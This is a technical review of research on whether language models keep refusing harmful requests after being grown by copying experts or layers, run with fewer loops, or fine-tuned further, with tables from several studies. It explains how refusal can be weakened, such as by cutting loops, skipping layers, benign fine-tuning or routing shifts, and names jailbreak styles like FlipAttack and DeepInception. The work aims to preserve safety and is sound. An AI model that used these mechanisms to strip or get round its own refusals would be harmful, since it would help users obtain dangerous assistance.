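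1. A grown model should keep refusing only where later training penalizes the loss of refusal. A developer could double the experts of a safety-trained model and continue pre-training on text that includes refusals of weapons requests but no refusals of fraud requests. The refusal gap should hold up on weapons and shrink on fraud. The ungrown twin should show the same pattern, because the prediction depends on the missing filter and not on copying. The prediction could fail if refusals on different topics rely on the same parts of the model, as *C-ΔΘ* suggests they largely do.

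2. If later training does protect refusal on both topics, the copies may divide the topics between them. Just after copying, disabling either copy should affect both topics about equally. After further training, disabling one copy should reduce the refusal gap mainly on weapons, and disabling the other should reduce it mainly on fraud. The division may well be incomplete. Force and colleagues calculate that when a gene has more than five regulatory regions, fewer than half of them have been divided up by the time the organism needs both copies.

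3. A copy may gain a new skill that refusal doesn't cover. For example, one copy might specialize in code during continued pre-training and become good at finding security flaws, although the original safety training contained no requests that required this skill. The grown model would then answer harmful requests that the smaller one could neither refuse reliably nor carry out. To tell whether growth is responsible, one would have to compare it with an ungrown twin that has learned the same skill. Refusal might still extend to the new skill if the rest of the network recognizes the harm.

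4. Uneven copying should change refusal immediately, through dosage. Suppose that experts A and B have equal router scores, so softmax gives each a share of 1/2. If the developer turns B into three identical experts and leaves A alone, there are four equal scores and A's share falls to 1/4. If A provides the push towards refusal, that push is only half as strong. If B provides it, its combined share rises to 3/4, and the model may start refusing harmless requests as well. This assumes that the router runs all four experts. In that case, subtracting ln 3 (about 1.1) from the score of each version of B would restore the original balance, because 3·e^(s − ln 3) = e^s.

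This is a practical concern when developers use gradients on general text to choose which experts to copy. If A matters mainly for refusal, that method would probably favour the experts that compete with A. Copying every expert equally and doubling K avoids the shift.

5. Any backup should weaken as the copies specialize. Just after copying, disabling one copy of an expert that supports refusal should do little damage, because an identical one remains. If the copies then divide the work, disabling the same one should do more damage after further training. If the damage stays small throughout, the tester should disable both copies together. A large drop in the refusal gap would mean that they still back each other up, while a small one would mean that refusal depends mostly on other parts of the model.

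## What happens to refusal when layers are repeated or removed?

Inserting a copied layer immediately changes a model's output, unless the copy's output weights start at zero. Nobody seems to have published a test of refusal in an ordinary language model with some layers repeated. The closest evidence comes from models designed to run the same layers several times, because researchers can change the number of repetitions without changing any weights.

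### What a copied layer does to a refusal signal

Placing a copy directly after a layer turns h + f(h) into h + f(h) + f(h + f(h)), where h is the residual stream entering the layer and f(h) is the layer's update. If f(h) is small, this roughly doubles the update.

Let r be a unit vector in a refusal direction, so the score r·h measures how far the model leans towards refusing. Suppose the model refuses if this score reaches 5 by the last layer. On a harmful request, one layer adds 3 to the score and the others add 3 in total. On a harmless question about weapons, that same layer adds 1.5 and the others add 2.5. The model refuses the harmful request, which scores 6, and answers the harmless question, which scores 4. Copying that layer raises the scores to about 9 and 5.5, so the model now refuses both.

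Copying a different layer could have the opposite effect. If a layer subtracts 2 from the harmful request's score while the others together add 8, copying it lowers the score from 6 to 4, and the model complies.

Doubling is only an approximation, because the copy's input already includes the original's output. Suppose a layer moves the refusal score halfway to a target of 6. If the score starts at 0, the original adds 3 but the copy adds only 1.5. If the layer moved the score all the way to 6, the copy would add nothing.

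Copying a layer can weaken refusal even if the layer has nothing to do with refusal, because the model normalizes the final vector before it predicts a token. Suppose that vector has a component of 3 in the refusal direction and 4 in another direction. Its length is 5, so scaling it to length one leaves a refusal component of 0.6. If the copied layer adds 3.2 in the other direction, the length rises to 7.8 and the scaled refusal component falls to 3/7.8, or about 0.38. Copying every layer should avoid most of this dilution, because all the components then grow together.

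The effect also depends on which layer is copied. Copying an early layer changes the input to every layer after it, including any that turn harm recognition into refusal, while copying the last layer leaves the earlier layers' computations unchanged. If a developer repeats a whole block, the first layer of the copy receives the output of the block's last layer, so the block has to be able to process its own output.

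### Repeated layers and capability

In mid-2024, a model called RYS-XLarge reached first place on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models on six benchmarks. Ng (2026) reports in *LLM Neuroanatomy* that he made it by repeating a block of seven middle layers in Qwen2-72B, without changing any weights. According to the follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, he chose the block using hard maths questions and a test of emotional intelligence, not the leaderboard's benchmarks.

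In the follow-up, Ng applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model with 64 layers. He repeated every contiguous block of layers and scored each version on 16 maths questions and 16 emotional-intelligence scenarios. Repeating blocks in the middle of the model often raised the scores, while repeating layers near either end lowered them. Repeating the best single block, which had 11 layers, raised the maths score by 0.12 and the emotional-intelligence score by 0.09, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

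Ng then retested 397 of the best candidates, including combinations of several blocks, on 120 maths questions and 139 scenarios. The largest combined gain was 0.129, compared with 0.240 in the original search. Picking the best of thousands of candidates using only 32 questions probably exaggerated the earlier gains. Even so, repeating layer 33 alone raised the emotional-intelligence score by 0.095 and the maths score by 0.018.

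Ng suggests that the middle layers can process their own output because they represent a sentence's content more than its language. To check this, he compared the model's internal states for four sentences. Translations of the same sentence had an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for different sentences in the same language. This fits his explanation, but four sentences is a very small sample.

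None of these tests measures refusal, and better scores on them wouldn't guarantee that it survives. In the original search, for example, repeating layer 27 raised the emotional-intelligence score by 0.013 but lowered the maths score by 0.041. Researchers often find strong refusal directions in the same middle layers that Ng found most useful to repeat. He has released four enlarged versions of Qwen3.5-27B, so anyone could compare their refusal gaps with the original's.

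Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, copied only the attention part of each layer. They found that duplicating it once or twice in the initial layers often improved performance on a range of language tasks, with or without fine-tuning. Ng found that repeating whole layers near the start did harm, so the best place to copy may depend on which part of the layer is copied. The reported gains are for language tasks and don't show what happened to refusal.

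### Running the same layers more often

A looped language model applies the same layers to each token several times, with each pass taking the previous pass's output as its input. Ouro-1.4B, for example, has 24 layers and runs them four times, so it does as much computation per token as a 96-layer model made of four copies of those layers. Running it for eight loops is equivalent to stacking a second copy of those 96 layers on top of the first.

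In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran two sizes of Ouro for one to eight loops, although they had trained both with only four. They gave the models 330 harmful requests, and another AI model scored how harmful the answers were. The answers became less harmful as the number of loops increased, even beyond the four used in training.

This is the closest thing to a safety test of stacked copies, and the extra passes showed no sign of damaging refusal. But the team didn't report how often the models refused harmless requests, so the gap between those refusals and refusals of harmful requests may not have improved. Ouro was also trained throughout to process its own output, so the result may not hold for ordinary models, which lack that training.

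### Running fewer loops

*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusal survives the opposite change, running fewer loops, which operators may do to save time and money. The study used four Ouro models and Huginn-0125. The Ouro models have 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters, and each size has a standard version and a "Thinking" version with extra training in reasoning. Huginn-0125 repeats only its middle layers and was trained with an average of 32 repetitions.

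The team used 260 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, including 100 of each on matching topics. An AI model trained to judge safety labelled the answers, and the team also checked for phrases that commonly open a refusal. With few loops, a model can produce repetitive text that neither refuses nor helps, which a judge may mistake for compliance. The team therefore discarded an answer if more than 25% of its three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or if more than 2% of its adjacent word pairs were the same word twice.

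They measured refusal in four ways:

1. Let the model answer normally, up to a fixed length.
2. Limit its reasoning and make it give a final answer, in case it would otherwise never reach one.
3. Cut each prompt's answers to the same length at every depth.
4. Compare the probabilities of a fixed complying sentence and a fixed refusal, without generating any text.

The table shows results from the first method. Harmful help is the share of harmful requests that received real assistance, and maths accuracy comes from 120 grade-school problems.

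| Model | Loops | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Refusal gap | Harmful help | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 0.887 | 0.150 | 0.737 | 0.079 | 0.783 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 2 | 0.716 | 0.151 | 0.565 | 0.236 | 0.700 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 0.664 | 0.400 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.433 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 | 0.873 | 0.046 | 0.827 | 0.038 | 0.775 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 2 | 0.705 | 0.062 | 0.644 | 0.205 | 0.692 |
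| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 0.306 | 0.173 | 0.133 | 0.622 | 0.308 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 | 0.885 | 0.050 | 0.834 | 0.035 | 0.800 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 2 | 0.862 | 0.061 | 0.801 | 0.054 | 0.783 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 0.596 | 0.133 | 0.463 | 0.344 | 0.517 |

At two loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its maths accuracy but gave harmful help about five times as often. Of its answers to harmful prompts, 99% passed the filter for broken text, so broken text doesn't explain the increase. The larger Thinking model hardly changed at two loops but refused much less often at one.

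Azizi and colleagues trained a simple classifier that could still tell harmful from harmless prompts using the model's internal state. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, its AUC (the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four. However, the refusal direction was still changing after the first loop. Its cosine similarity to the final direction at that point was 0.41 in Ouro-1.4B and 0.49 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, but 0.84 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which kept the most refusal.

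The team concludes that the later loops turn harm recognition into refusal, but their interventions only partly support this. Adding the final refusal direction to the one-loop state of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking raised its refusal gap from −0.17 to 0.22. In the other two models, adding the direction increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts. Removing the direction at full depth cut refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 13% in Ouro-1.4B, but had a smaller effect in the two Thinking models, where refusals fell from 98% to 75% and from 95% to 89%.

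### How certain is the effect?

The first three measurements agreed closely at two loops or more. The fourth, in which the model generates no text, gave mixed results. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the share of harmful prompts on which the model preferred the complying sentence rose from 40.5% at four loops to 77% at one, while the share for harmless prompts barely changed. In Ouro-1.4B, the average preference on harmful prompts shifted towards compliance, but the share of them on which the model preferred the complying sentence fell slightly. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no effect.

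It is also less certain that refusal fades faster than maths ability. At one loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 16% of its refusal gap and 40% of its maths accuracy. The 95% interval for the difference was 5 to 43 percentage points, but it was based on only 98 harmful and 75 harmless answers that passed the filter. For the other two models, the interval included zero. Harmful help was less common when scored by a second, larger judge model, but it still rose as the number of loops fell.

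As released, Huginn-0125 distinguished poorly between harmful and harmless requests, with a refusal gap of only 0.333, so Azizi and colleagues safety-trained it themselves. The safety-trained model gave harmful help 3.1% of the time at its full 32 loops and 4.0% at eight, so removing three-quarters of the loops made little difference. At four loops, the rate rose to 19.4%.

*Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found a less regular pattern in the two Ouro models without extra reasoning training. On plain harmful requests, Ouro-1.4B gave harmful answers 25.9%, 39.3%, 26.9% and 24.4% of the time at one, two, three and four loops. For Ouro-2.6B, the figures were 41.1%, 21.7%, 29.6% and 28.3%. On prompts designed to overcome refusal, harmful answers were less common at one loop than at four. The two teams used different prompts and judges, and Wang, Qi and colleagues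 didn't filter out repetitive text. Their judge also ignored vague or very short answers, so a one-loop model may sometimes have seemed safe because it couldn't give a usable answer.

These experiments removed repetitions of shared weights that the models had used throughout training. They show that refusal can depend on depth, but they don't show that adding copied layers weakens it. A model with copied layers still has all its original layers, and Ouro's results at eight loops suggest that extra passes can make answers less harmful.

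### Removing layers from ordinary models

As a control, Azizi and colleagues removed layers from two dense models with 28 layers each. With two layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 62.5% of its maths accuracy. With one layer removed, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct kept 81% of its gap and 51% of its accuracy. Refusal declined less than maths accuracy in both models, the opposite of what happened in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. However, the usable range was narrow, since only 35% of Qwen3's answers to harmful prompts passed the text filter after two layers were removed.

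Li and Harris (2026) found in *SafeDepth* that ordinary models can also lose refusal before other abilities. They tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that skip some layers for some tokens to save computation. With one such method, FlexiDepth, the share of unsafe answers to disguised harmful requests rose from 8.3% for the full model to 41.7%, while accuracy on grade-school maths fell only from 70.4% to 65.7%. On plainer harmful requests, unsafe answers rose only from 0.3% to 1.6%.

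Training may explain the difference from the Qwen models. FlexiDepth trains a small router to skip layers while preserving general performance, whereas the Qwen models had no training to repair the damage from losing layers. Training that protects general ability but not refusal could easily produce a model that works well but refuses less. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models and prompts.

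Li and Harris then restored the skipped layers at different stages. Restoring them while the model processed the prompt cut unsafe answers from 41.7% to 9.6%, while restoring them only during the answer cut the rate to 36.4%. Potraghloo and colleagues similarly found that reducing the number of active experts caused most of the damage during the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer. In Li and Harris's experiment, however, restoring layers only for the prompt raised refusals of harmless requests from 12% to 27.6%. Restoring them at both stages gave 7.6% unsafe answers and 7.2% refusals of harmless requests.

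The choice of layer to restore mattered more than the amount of computation. Restoring only layer 18 or layer 20 during the prompt lowered unsafe answers from 50% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 lowered them only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. These rates are consistent with a sample of 32 prompts, so the exact ranking of layers is uncertain. Most refusals didn't depend on any single layer. In another test, skipping one later layer turned a refusal into harmful compliance in 6 cases and left the refusal unchanged in 170.

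Li and Harris used these findings to build SafeDepth, which learns which layers to run for each token while leaving the model's weights unchanged. A small router first learns to skip layers without harming general performance. When the model gives an unsafe answer, SafeDepth changes some of the router's decisions, regenerates the whole answer, and trains the router to favour changes that made the answer safe. Some of those changes skip a layer that would otherwise have run.

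SafeDepth gave unsafe answers to 30.2% of the disguised requests, down from FlexiDepth's 41.7%. On a separate test, it cut refusals of harmless requests from 12% to 4%. It was still much less safe than the full model. It also used about 35% more computation than the full model on the disguised requests, because its answers were about twice as long. The full model refused more often, and refusals tend to be short.

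### Why random-depth training helped

Azizi and colleagues also tried to make refusal less dependent on the number of loops. They trained Ouro-1.4B on 1,200 harmful requests paired with refusals, 600 ordinary instructions and 600 worked maths problems. Ordinary safety training calculates the loss only from the output after the last loop, while random-depth training calculates it from the output after one of the four loops, picked at random for each example. The figures for the two trained versions in this table are averages of three runs.

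| Safety training | Loops | Harmless requests refused | Refusal gap | Harmful help | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 4 | 0.150 | 0.737 | 0.079 | 0.783 |
| None added | 1 | 0.400 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.433 |
| Last loop only | 4 | 0.203 | 0.765 | 0.009 | 0.789 |
| Last loop only | 1 | 0.899 | 0.066 | 0.029 | 0.331 |
| Random loop | 4 | 0.174 | 0.796 | 0.014 | 0.750 |
| Random loop | 1 | 0.549 | 0.430 | 0.013 | 0.294 |

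After ordinary safety training, the one-loop model rarely gave harmful help, but only because it refused almost everything. All the loops share weights, so an update that encourages refusal after the fourth loop also affects the first. This training doesn't penalize the model for refusing a maths problem after one loop, when its refusal direction hasn't settled. In random-depth training, about a quarter of the examples test the output after one loop. Half of the examples overall are harmless, so the model learns when not to refuse at that depth too.

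Wang, Qi and colleagues saw a similar side effect when they fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B using only the output after the fourth loop. In one test, the fine-tuned model refused 1.2% of the harmless prompts with four loops but 62.8% with two.

After random-depth training, the one-loop model still refused more than half of harmless requests. The team says the training did not reduce accuracy at full depth, which was true of the first run. Average accuracy over three runs was slightly lower than the untrained model's, but the difference is within the sampling error for 120 problems.

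The results for Huginn-0125 were less favourable. At four loops, the model helped with 4.0% of harmful requests after random-depth training, compared with 19.4% after ordinary safety training. But the refusal gap also fell, from 0.453 to 0.379, so the model got no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Training at every depth doesn't always work either. Wang, Qi and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other, and averaged the loss over all four loops. The model then gave harmful answers to 19.6% of plain harmful requests, compared with 17.7% after the same training at the last loop only. In 44% of the pairs both answers were unsafe, so the model often learned to prefer one unsafe answer to another. A more elaborate method, which labelled each answer as safe or unsafe and gave later loops their own small adjustments, reduced the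 rate to 3.9%. Removing the safety labels weakened this method more than removing any other part. Azizi and colleagues' success may therefore have depended on giving the model explicit refusals to learn from, as well as on varying the depth.

Both teams changed the training, but running fewer loops can do less damage to refusal even without that. Ouro has a built-in rule for stopping early. Azizi and colleagues reject it as a safeguard because it doesn't run more loops for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Yet in Ouro-1.4B, at the setting that stops earliest, the rule kept a refusal gap of 0.70 with an average of 1.85 loops. They estimate that using a fixed number of loops for every prompt would have given a gap of 0.47 with the same computation. The rule had little or no advantage in the two Thinking models.

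A developer who plans to deepen a safety-trained model could repeat randomly chosen layers during safety training, using both harmful and harmless examples, in an approach similar to random-depth training. The model might then keep its refusal gap when the developer inserts permanent copies of layers. Nobody has tested this, and it wouldn't prevent later training from weakening refusal as the copies diverge.

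## What happens when a safety-trained model is expanded and trained further?

A few teams have grown post-trained models and trained them further. The extra training can weaken refusal by itself, and nobody seems to have run the full comparison that would separate its effect from that of growth.

### How much refusal can ordinary training remove?

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight safety-trained chat models on five ordinary datasets, without enlarging the models. They sent 288 harmful requests to each of the 138 resulting models. For 84 of them, the compliance rate was at least 10 percentage points higher than before fine-tuning.

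The type of data made a large difference. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers, weakened refusal by that much in all 21 standard fine-tunes of the seven dense models, with a median rise of 22 points. The maths problems in GSM8K did so in only one model, and medical exam questions did so in none. Maths data is not always safe, though. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models in which Cao, Lyu and colleagues saw almost no change.

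The standard recipe used only 1,600 examples in 200 steps. Among the runs that ended with weakened refusal, harmful compliance rose by 22 points, 9 of them in the first 25 steps. The recipe changed only the attention blocks, which expert upcycling doesn't copy, so a grown model could lose refusal through changes to those blocks alone. Training all the weights did more damage. Llama complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before training on instruction data, 34–59% after the standard recipe, and 54–84% after training all the weights.

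The fine-tuned models could still recognize harm. The team trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal state at the end of a request, and it separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models. But at the last token before the answer, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the others. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that carries out refusal. (This "routing" is unrelated to the routers in a mixture of experts.) A tester could apply the original model's classifier to a grown model at the matching layers to see whether refusal fails in the same way.

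Further training doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers continued training finished assistants on about 728 million tokens of ordinary conversations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour generally stayed at its post-training level. This held whether or not text about well-behaved AI had been added to the pre-training data. The experiment measured misaligned behaviour broadly rather than refusal in particular, but it shows that developers can't assume safety declines by a fixed amount with each token of further training.

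### Separating growth from later training

Measuring the effect of growth alone requires four versions of the same safety-trained model. The developer grows two and leaves two at their original size, then trains one of each pair on general text alone and the other on general text mixed with safety data. The safety data pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. All four train on the same number of tokens. The refusal rates in this table are invented.

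| | Later training without safety data | Later training with safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Original size | 90% | 95% |
| Grown | 85% | 95% |

In this example, growth lowers refusal by 5 points, but only when the safety data are missing. This is a statistical interaction, because the effect of growth depends on whether the safety data are included. Its size is (90 − 85) − (95 − 95) = 5 points. A developer would conclude from this result that growth makes refusal more fragile and that safety data can make up for it.

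Detecting differences this small takes many prompts. To compare refusal rates p_1 and p_2, the approximate number of harmful prompts for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] / (p_1 − p_2)²,

where 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For rates of 95% and 90%, n is 7.85 × 0.1375/0.0025, or about 430. With only 100 prompts per model, the chance of detecting the difference falls to about 27%.

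Estimating the interaction takes more prompts, because the estimate combines the sampling errors of four models. With the rates in the table, the sum in square brackets rises to 0.3125, so each model needs about 980 prompts. That makes about 3,900 answers in total, compared with 860 for the simpler comparison. If two models both refuse 10% of harmless prompts, detecting a fall in the refusal gap from 0.85 to 0.80 takes about 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts per model.

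Sending every model the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed to compare them, if the models tend to fail on the same ones. For example, if 7% of the prompts draw a refusal only from the better model and 2% only from the worse one, about 275 prompts are enough to distinguish a 95% refusal rate from a 90% one.

Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. When Cao, Lyu and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with three random seeds, harmful compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A spread of 5 points among three runs suggests a standard deviation of roughly 3. At that level, detecting a 5-point effect of growth would take about six training runs of each version, even with unlimited prompts, and detecting a 5-point interaction would take about twelve. Long runs of continued pre-training may vary by a different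 amount, but with only one grown model and one ungrown twin, researchers can probably detect only large effects.

### Turning copies into safety experts

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, grew six finished chat and reasoning models and trained the copies to handle harmful requests. Their method changes only three layers of each model:

1. At every layer, train a linear classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal state at the last token. Choose the three layers whose classifiers have the lowest loss on new examples. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these were layers 13, 17 and 18.
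2. Copy the feed-forward block in each chosen layer three times, and add a router that runs two of the four blocks for each token. The original block becomes the general expert and the copies become safety experts.
3. Freeze the original block and stop the router from selecting it. Train the copies and the router on safe answers to 1,000 harmful requests.
4. Freeze all the experts and let the router select the original again. Train only the router, using the same 1,000 harmful requests and 915 harmless ones.

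The last step adds a penalty of −log p_safety for a harmful request and −log p_general for a harmless one, where p_safety is the router's total weight on the three copies and p_general is its weight on the original. This trains the router to send harmful requests to the copies and harmless ones to the original.

The copying in step 2 does not change the model's outputs, so any later change in safety comes from training. The table compares the method with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with a grown model trained on all the data in a single stage. General ability is the average score on three benchmarks covering knowledge, maths and programming.

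| Model | Version | Safe answers to disguised harmful requests (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 65.2 | 93.6 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned, not grown | 77.6 | 90.8 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Grown, one stage | 74.0 | 93.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UpSafe°C | 90.8 | 94.0 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 40.4 | 96.4 | 60.4 |
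| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned, not grown | 62.0 | 80.0 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grown, one stage | 61.6 | 82.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | UpSafe°C | 72.4 | 82.0 | 61.0 |

Llama became much safer with no visible drawbacks, while Qwen also began to refuse many more harmless requests. On a harder set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, full or partial refusals rose from 28% to 40% with UpSafe°C and to 41% with ordinary fine-tuning. The safety figures are somewhat inflated because an answer counted as safe unless the AI judge gave it the worst of five scores.

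The fine-tuned model in the table differs from the UpSafe°C model in more than expansion. For Llama, ordinary fine-tuning adjusted about 21 million parameters, whereas UpSafe°C trained 1.6 billion in the copies and routers. The single-stage version is a fairer comparison for the training method because it has the same architecture, and its results suggest that much of the benefit came from training in two stages. The choice of layers also mattered. Llama answered 76.0% of the disguised requests safely when layers 8 to 10 were converted, and 88.4% when layers 13 to 15 were converted.

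UpSafe°C shows that a developer can give copied parts a safety role, but not that refusal survives growth on its own, because both stages of training included harmful requests paired with safe answers and the original blocks stayed frozen throughout. Sun, Yu and colleagues didn't test a model grown and then trained without safety data, so the bottom-left cell of the two-by-two comparison is empty.

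### When training changes the routing

In a mixture of experts, further training can change both which experts process a harmful request and what those experts do. Two teams have studied this in existing models, without growing them.

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured how far the routing of a harmful request moves during fine-tuning:

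d(x) = Σ p_i(x) · log(p_i(x)/q_i(x)), summed over all experts,

where p_i(x) is the original router's probability for expert i and q_i(x) is the probability after fine-tuning. The drift d(x) is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. It grew as training continued, even on the benign Alpaca data, and the models gave more harmful answers as it grew.

In its main experiments, the team fine-tuned models on 5,000 ordinary examples, such as dialogue summaries, mixed with 500 harmful ones. A safety classifier judged the models' answers to a standard set of harmful requests. The share of OLMoE's answers judged unsafe rose from 0 to 62.0%. The team's method, SafeMoE, adds a penalty on d(x), which it computes from 100 harmful instructions and applies at intervals during training. With this penalty, OLMoE's share after fine-tuning was 5.0%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's was 1.0%, compared with 70.0% without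 the penalty. OLMoE's summaries were almost as good as without the penalty (48.9 against 49.3), and training took about 2% longer.

Adding safe examples to the fine-tuning data was less reliable. It lowered the score from 70.0 to 25.0 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but only from 62.0 to 46.0 in OLMoE. Safety data can therefore help without fully protecting refusal, at least when the training data also contain harmful examples.

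SafeMoE uses a penalty to hold the router's scores in place. Those scores depend on what earlier layers compute, so the penalty also limits how far those computations can change. It could protect refusal partly by preserving the model's internal state, so SafeMoE's success doesn't prove that routing alone caused the damage.

To adapt the penalty for use with expert upcycling, a developer could apply it to the total probability of each expert and its copy. This would keep harmful requests going to versions of the same experts while still allowing an expert and its copy to handle different inputs. Nobody has tested this, and it wouldn't stop the experts themselves from losing their refusal behavior.

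Routing can also make safety training look more thorough than it is. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained all of OLMoE's weights so that the model would refuse harmful requests disguised in one of three ways. They then made the trained model process each prompt with the original model's routing. The table shows the share of harmless responses before and after this routing change, for ordinary safety training and for their own method, RASA.

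| Disguise | Original model | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Ordinary training corrects some of the behaviour of the experts responsible for harmful answers, since the model still kept 27–49% of its improvement with the old routing. Liang, Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that training mostly steers disguised requests away from these experts and leaves them uncorrected. The responsible experts ran only 15–18% less often after training. Part of the improvement lost with the old routing may also be due to forcing experts to work with routes they hadn't trained with.

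RASA, like MESA, trains a selected group of experts. It selects those that run more often on disguised requests that succeed than on the same requests in plain form, which the model refuses. It first trains these experts, about 10–15% of each layer, while keeping the router fixed. It then trains the router to treat disguised requests more like plain ones.

To check that these experts mattered, the team returned them to their original weights, which cut harmlessness from 1.00 to 0.31. Doing the same to an equal number of random experts cut it only to 0.92. RASA also increased refusals of harmless requests, from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3-30B-A3B when the team trained against all three disguises.

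If a model's refusals depend on avoiding certain experts, expert upcycling with a fixed K (the number of experts used per token) could bring those experts back into use. A second round of safety training after growth could create the same weakness by routing requests away from copies that have stopped refusing. Restoring the earlier routing, as Liang, Wang and colleagues did, could show whether this has happened.

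### Does freezing the original protect it?

A developer can leave the original components unchanged and train only the additions. Suppose that a router splits a token between a frozen original block, with weight p_0, and one new expert E. The output is

p_0·FFN(x) + (1 − p_0)·E(x) = FFN(x) + (1 − p_0)·(E(x) − FFN(x)).

The second term is the change from the original block. It is zero if the router sends the token entirely to the original block, and it can become large if the router sends the token mostly to an expert that has changed a lot. If the rest of the model is also frozen, a request that goes entirely to the original block in every layer gets exactly the same answer as it would from the original model.

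In *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026) copied the feed-forward blocks of two base models to make a biomedical expert and a legal expert, and kept the originals as general experts. Using 256 examples from each domain, they first trained the router to send general text to the original block and to keep specialized text away from the wrong specialist. They then trained each new expert on its own subject, along with the router, and froze everything else. The router sent 90–98% of specialized inputs to the right expert, compared with 43–70% without this method.

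The experiments didn't test safety, and the base models had no trained refusals to preserve. If a developer applied the method to a safety-trained model, the router might treat a request for help with poisoning someone as biomedical text and send it to the biomedical expert, whose training may have included no refusals. The frozen original block would still contain whatever it had contributed to refusal, but it would have little influence on the answer. The developer could possibly prevent this by also training the router to send harmful biomedical and legal requests to the original block.

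Freezing gives weaker protection when the additions are layers, because every token passes through them. LLaMA-Pro, a method from 2024, inserts new layers between groups of existing ones and trains only the new layers. The enlarged model starts with the same outputs as the original. But as the new layers learn, the frozen layers after them receive different inputs, and a new layer can cancel a refusal signal that a frozen layer has added. In Cao, Wang and Aletras's tests, Llama-3.1-8B's average on general benchmarks fell from 67.8 to 66.9 with LLaMA-Pro, and to 51.6 when they trained all the original weights. It is unknown whether LLaMA-Pro protects refusal as well as it protects general ability.

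Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, measured safety in an expanded model. They used their BAR method to add separate experts for maths, code, tool use and safety to a post-trained assistant with 7 billion parameters. They froze the assistant's own feed-forward blocks and made the new experts from copies of those blocks from before post-training, so the experts started without the changes that post-training had made.

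The original assistant averaged 51.3 on five safety benchmarks. Adding the maths, code and tool-use experts raised the score to 74.9, and adding the safety expert as well raised it to 94.0. The first rise probably came from the general post-training data that the team mixed into every expert's training. When they fine-tuned the maths expert only on maths, the model's safety score was 43.2, compared with 72.7 when they included the general data.

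Keeping the original frozen isn't enough to preserve safety. The score of 43.2 was 8 points below the starting assistant's 51.3, even though the original feed-forward blocks were still there and this stage of training also left attention unchanged. Narrow training didn't always lower safety, however. The scores were 65.4 for code and 73.2 for tool use, both above the starting assistant's.

BAR also gives a rough comparison between grown and ungrown models when later training includes safety data. The complete grown model scored 94.0 on safety, and an ungrown model trained on the new domains one after another scored 93.1. Growth made little difference to safety here, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

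Even a router that always chose the original block might not reproduce the original model if other parts had changed. BAR unfreezes attention during reinforcement learning and then averages the resulting versions of the attention blocks. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (Fanì and Ersoy, 2026) also averages the attention blocks of several fine-tuned models when combining the models into a mixture of experts. In both cases, the preserved feed-forward blocks receive inputs from attention blocks that differ from the original model's.

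### How the predictions hold up

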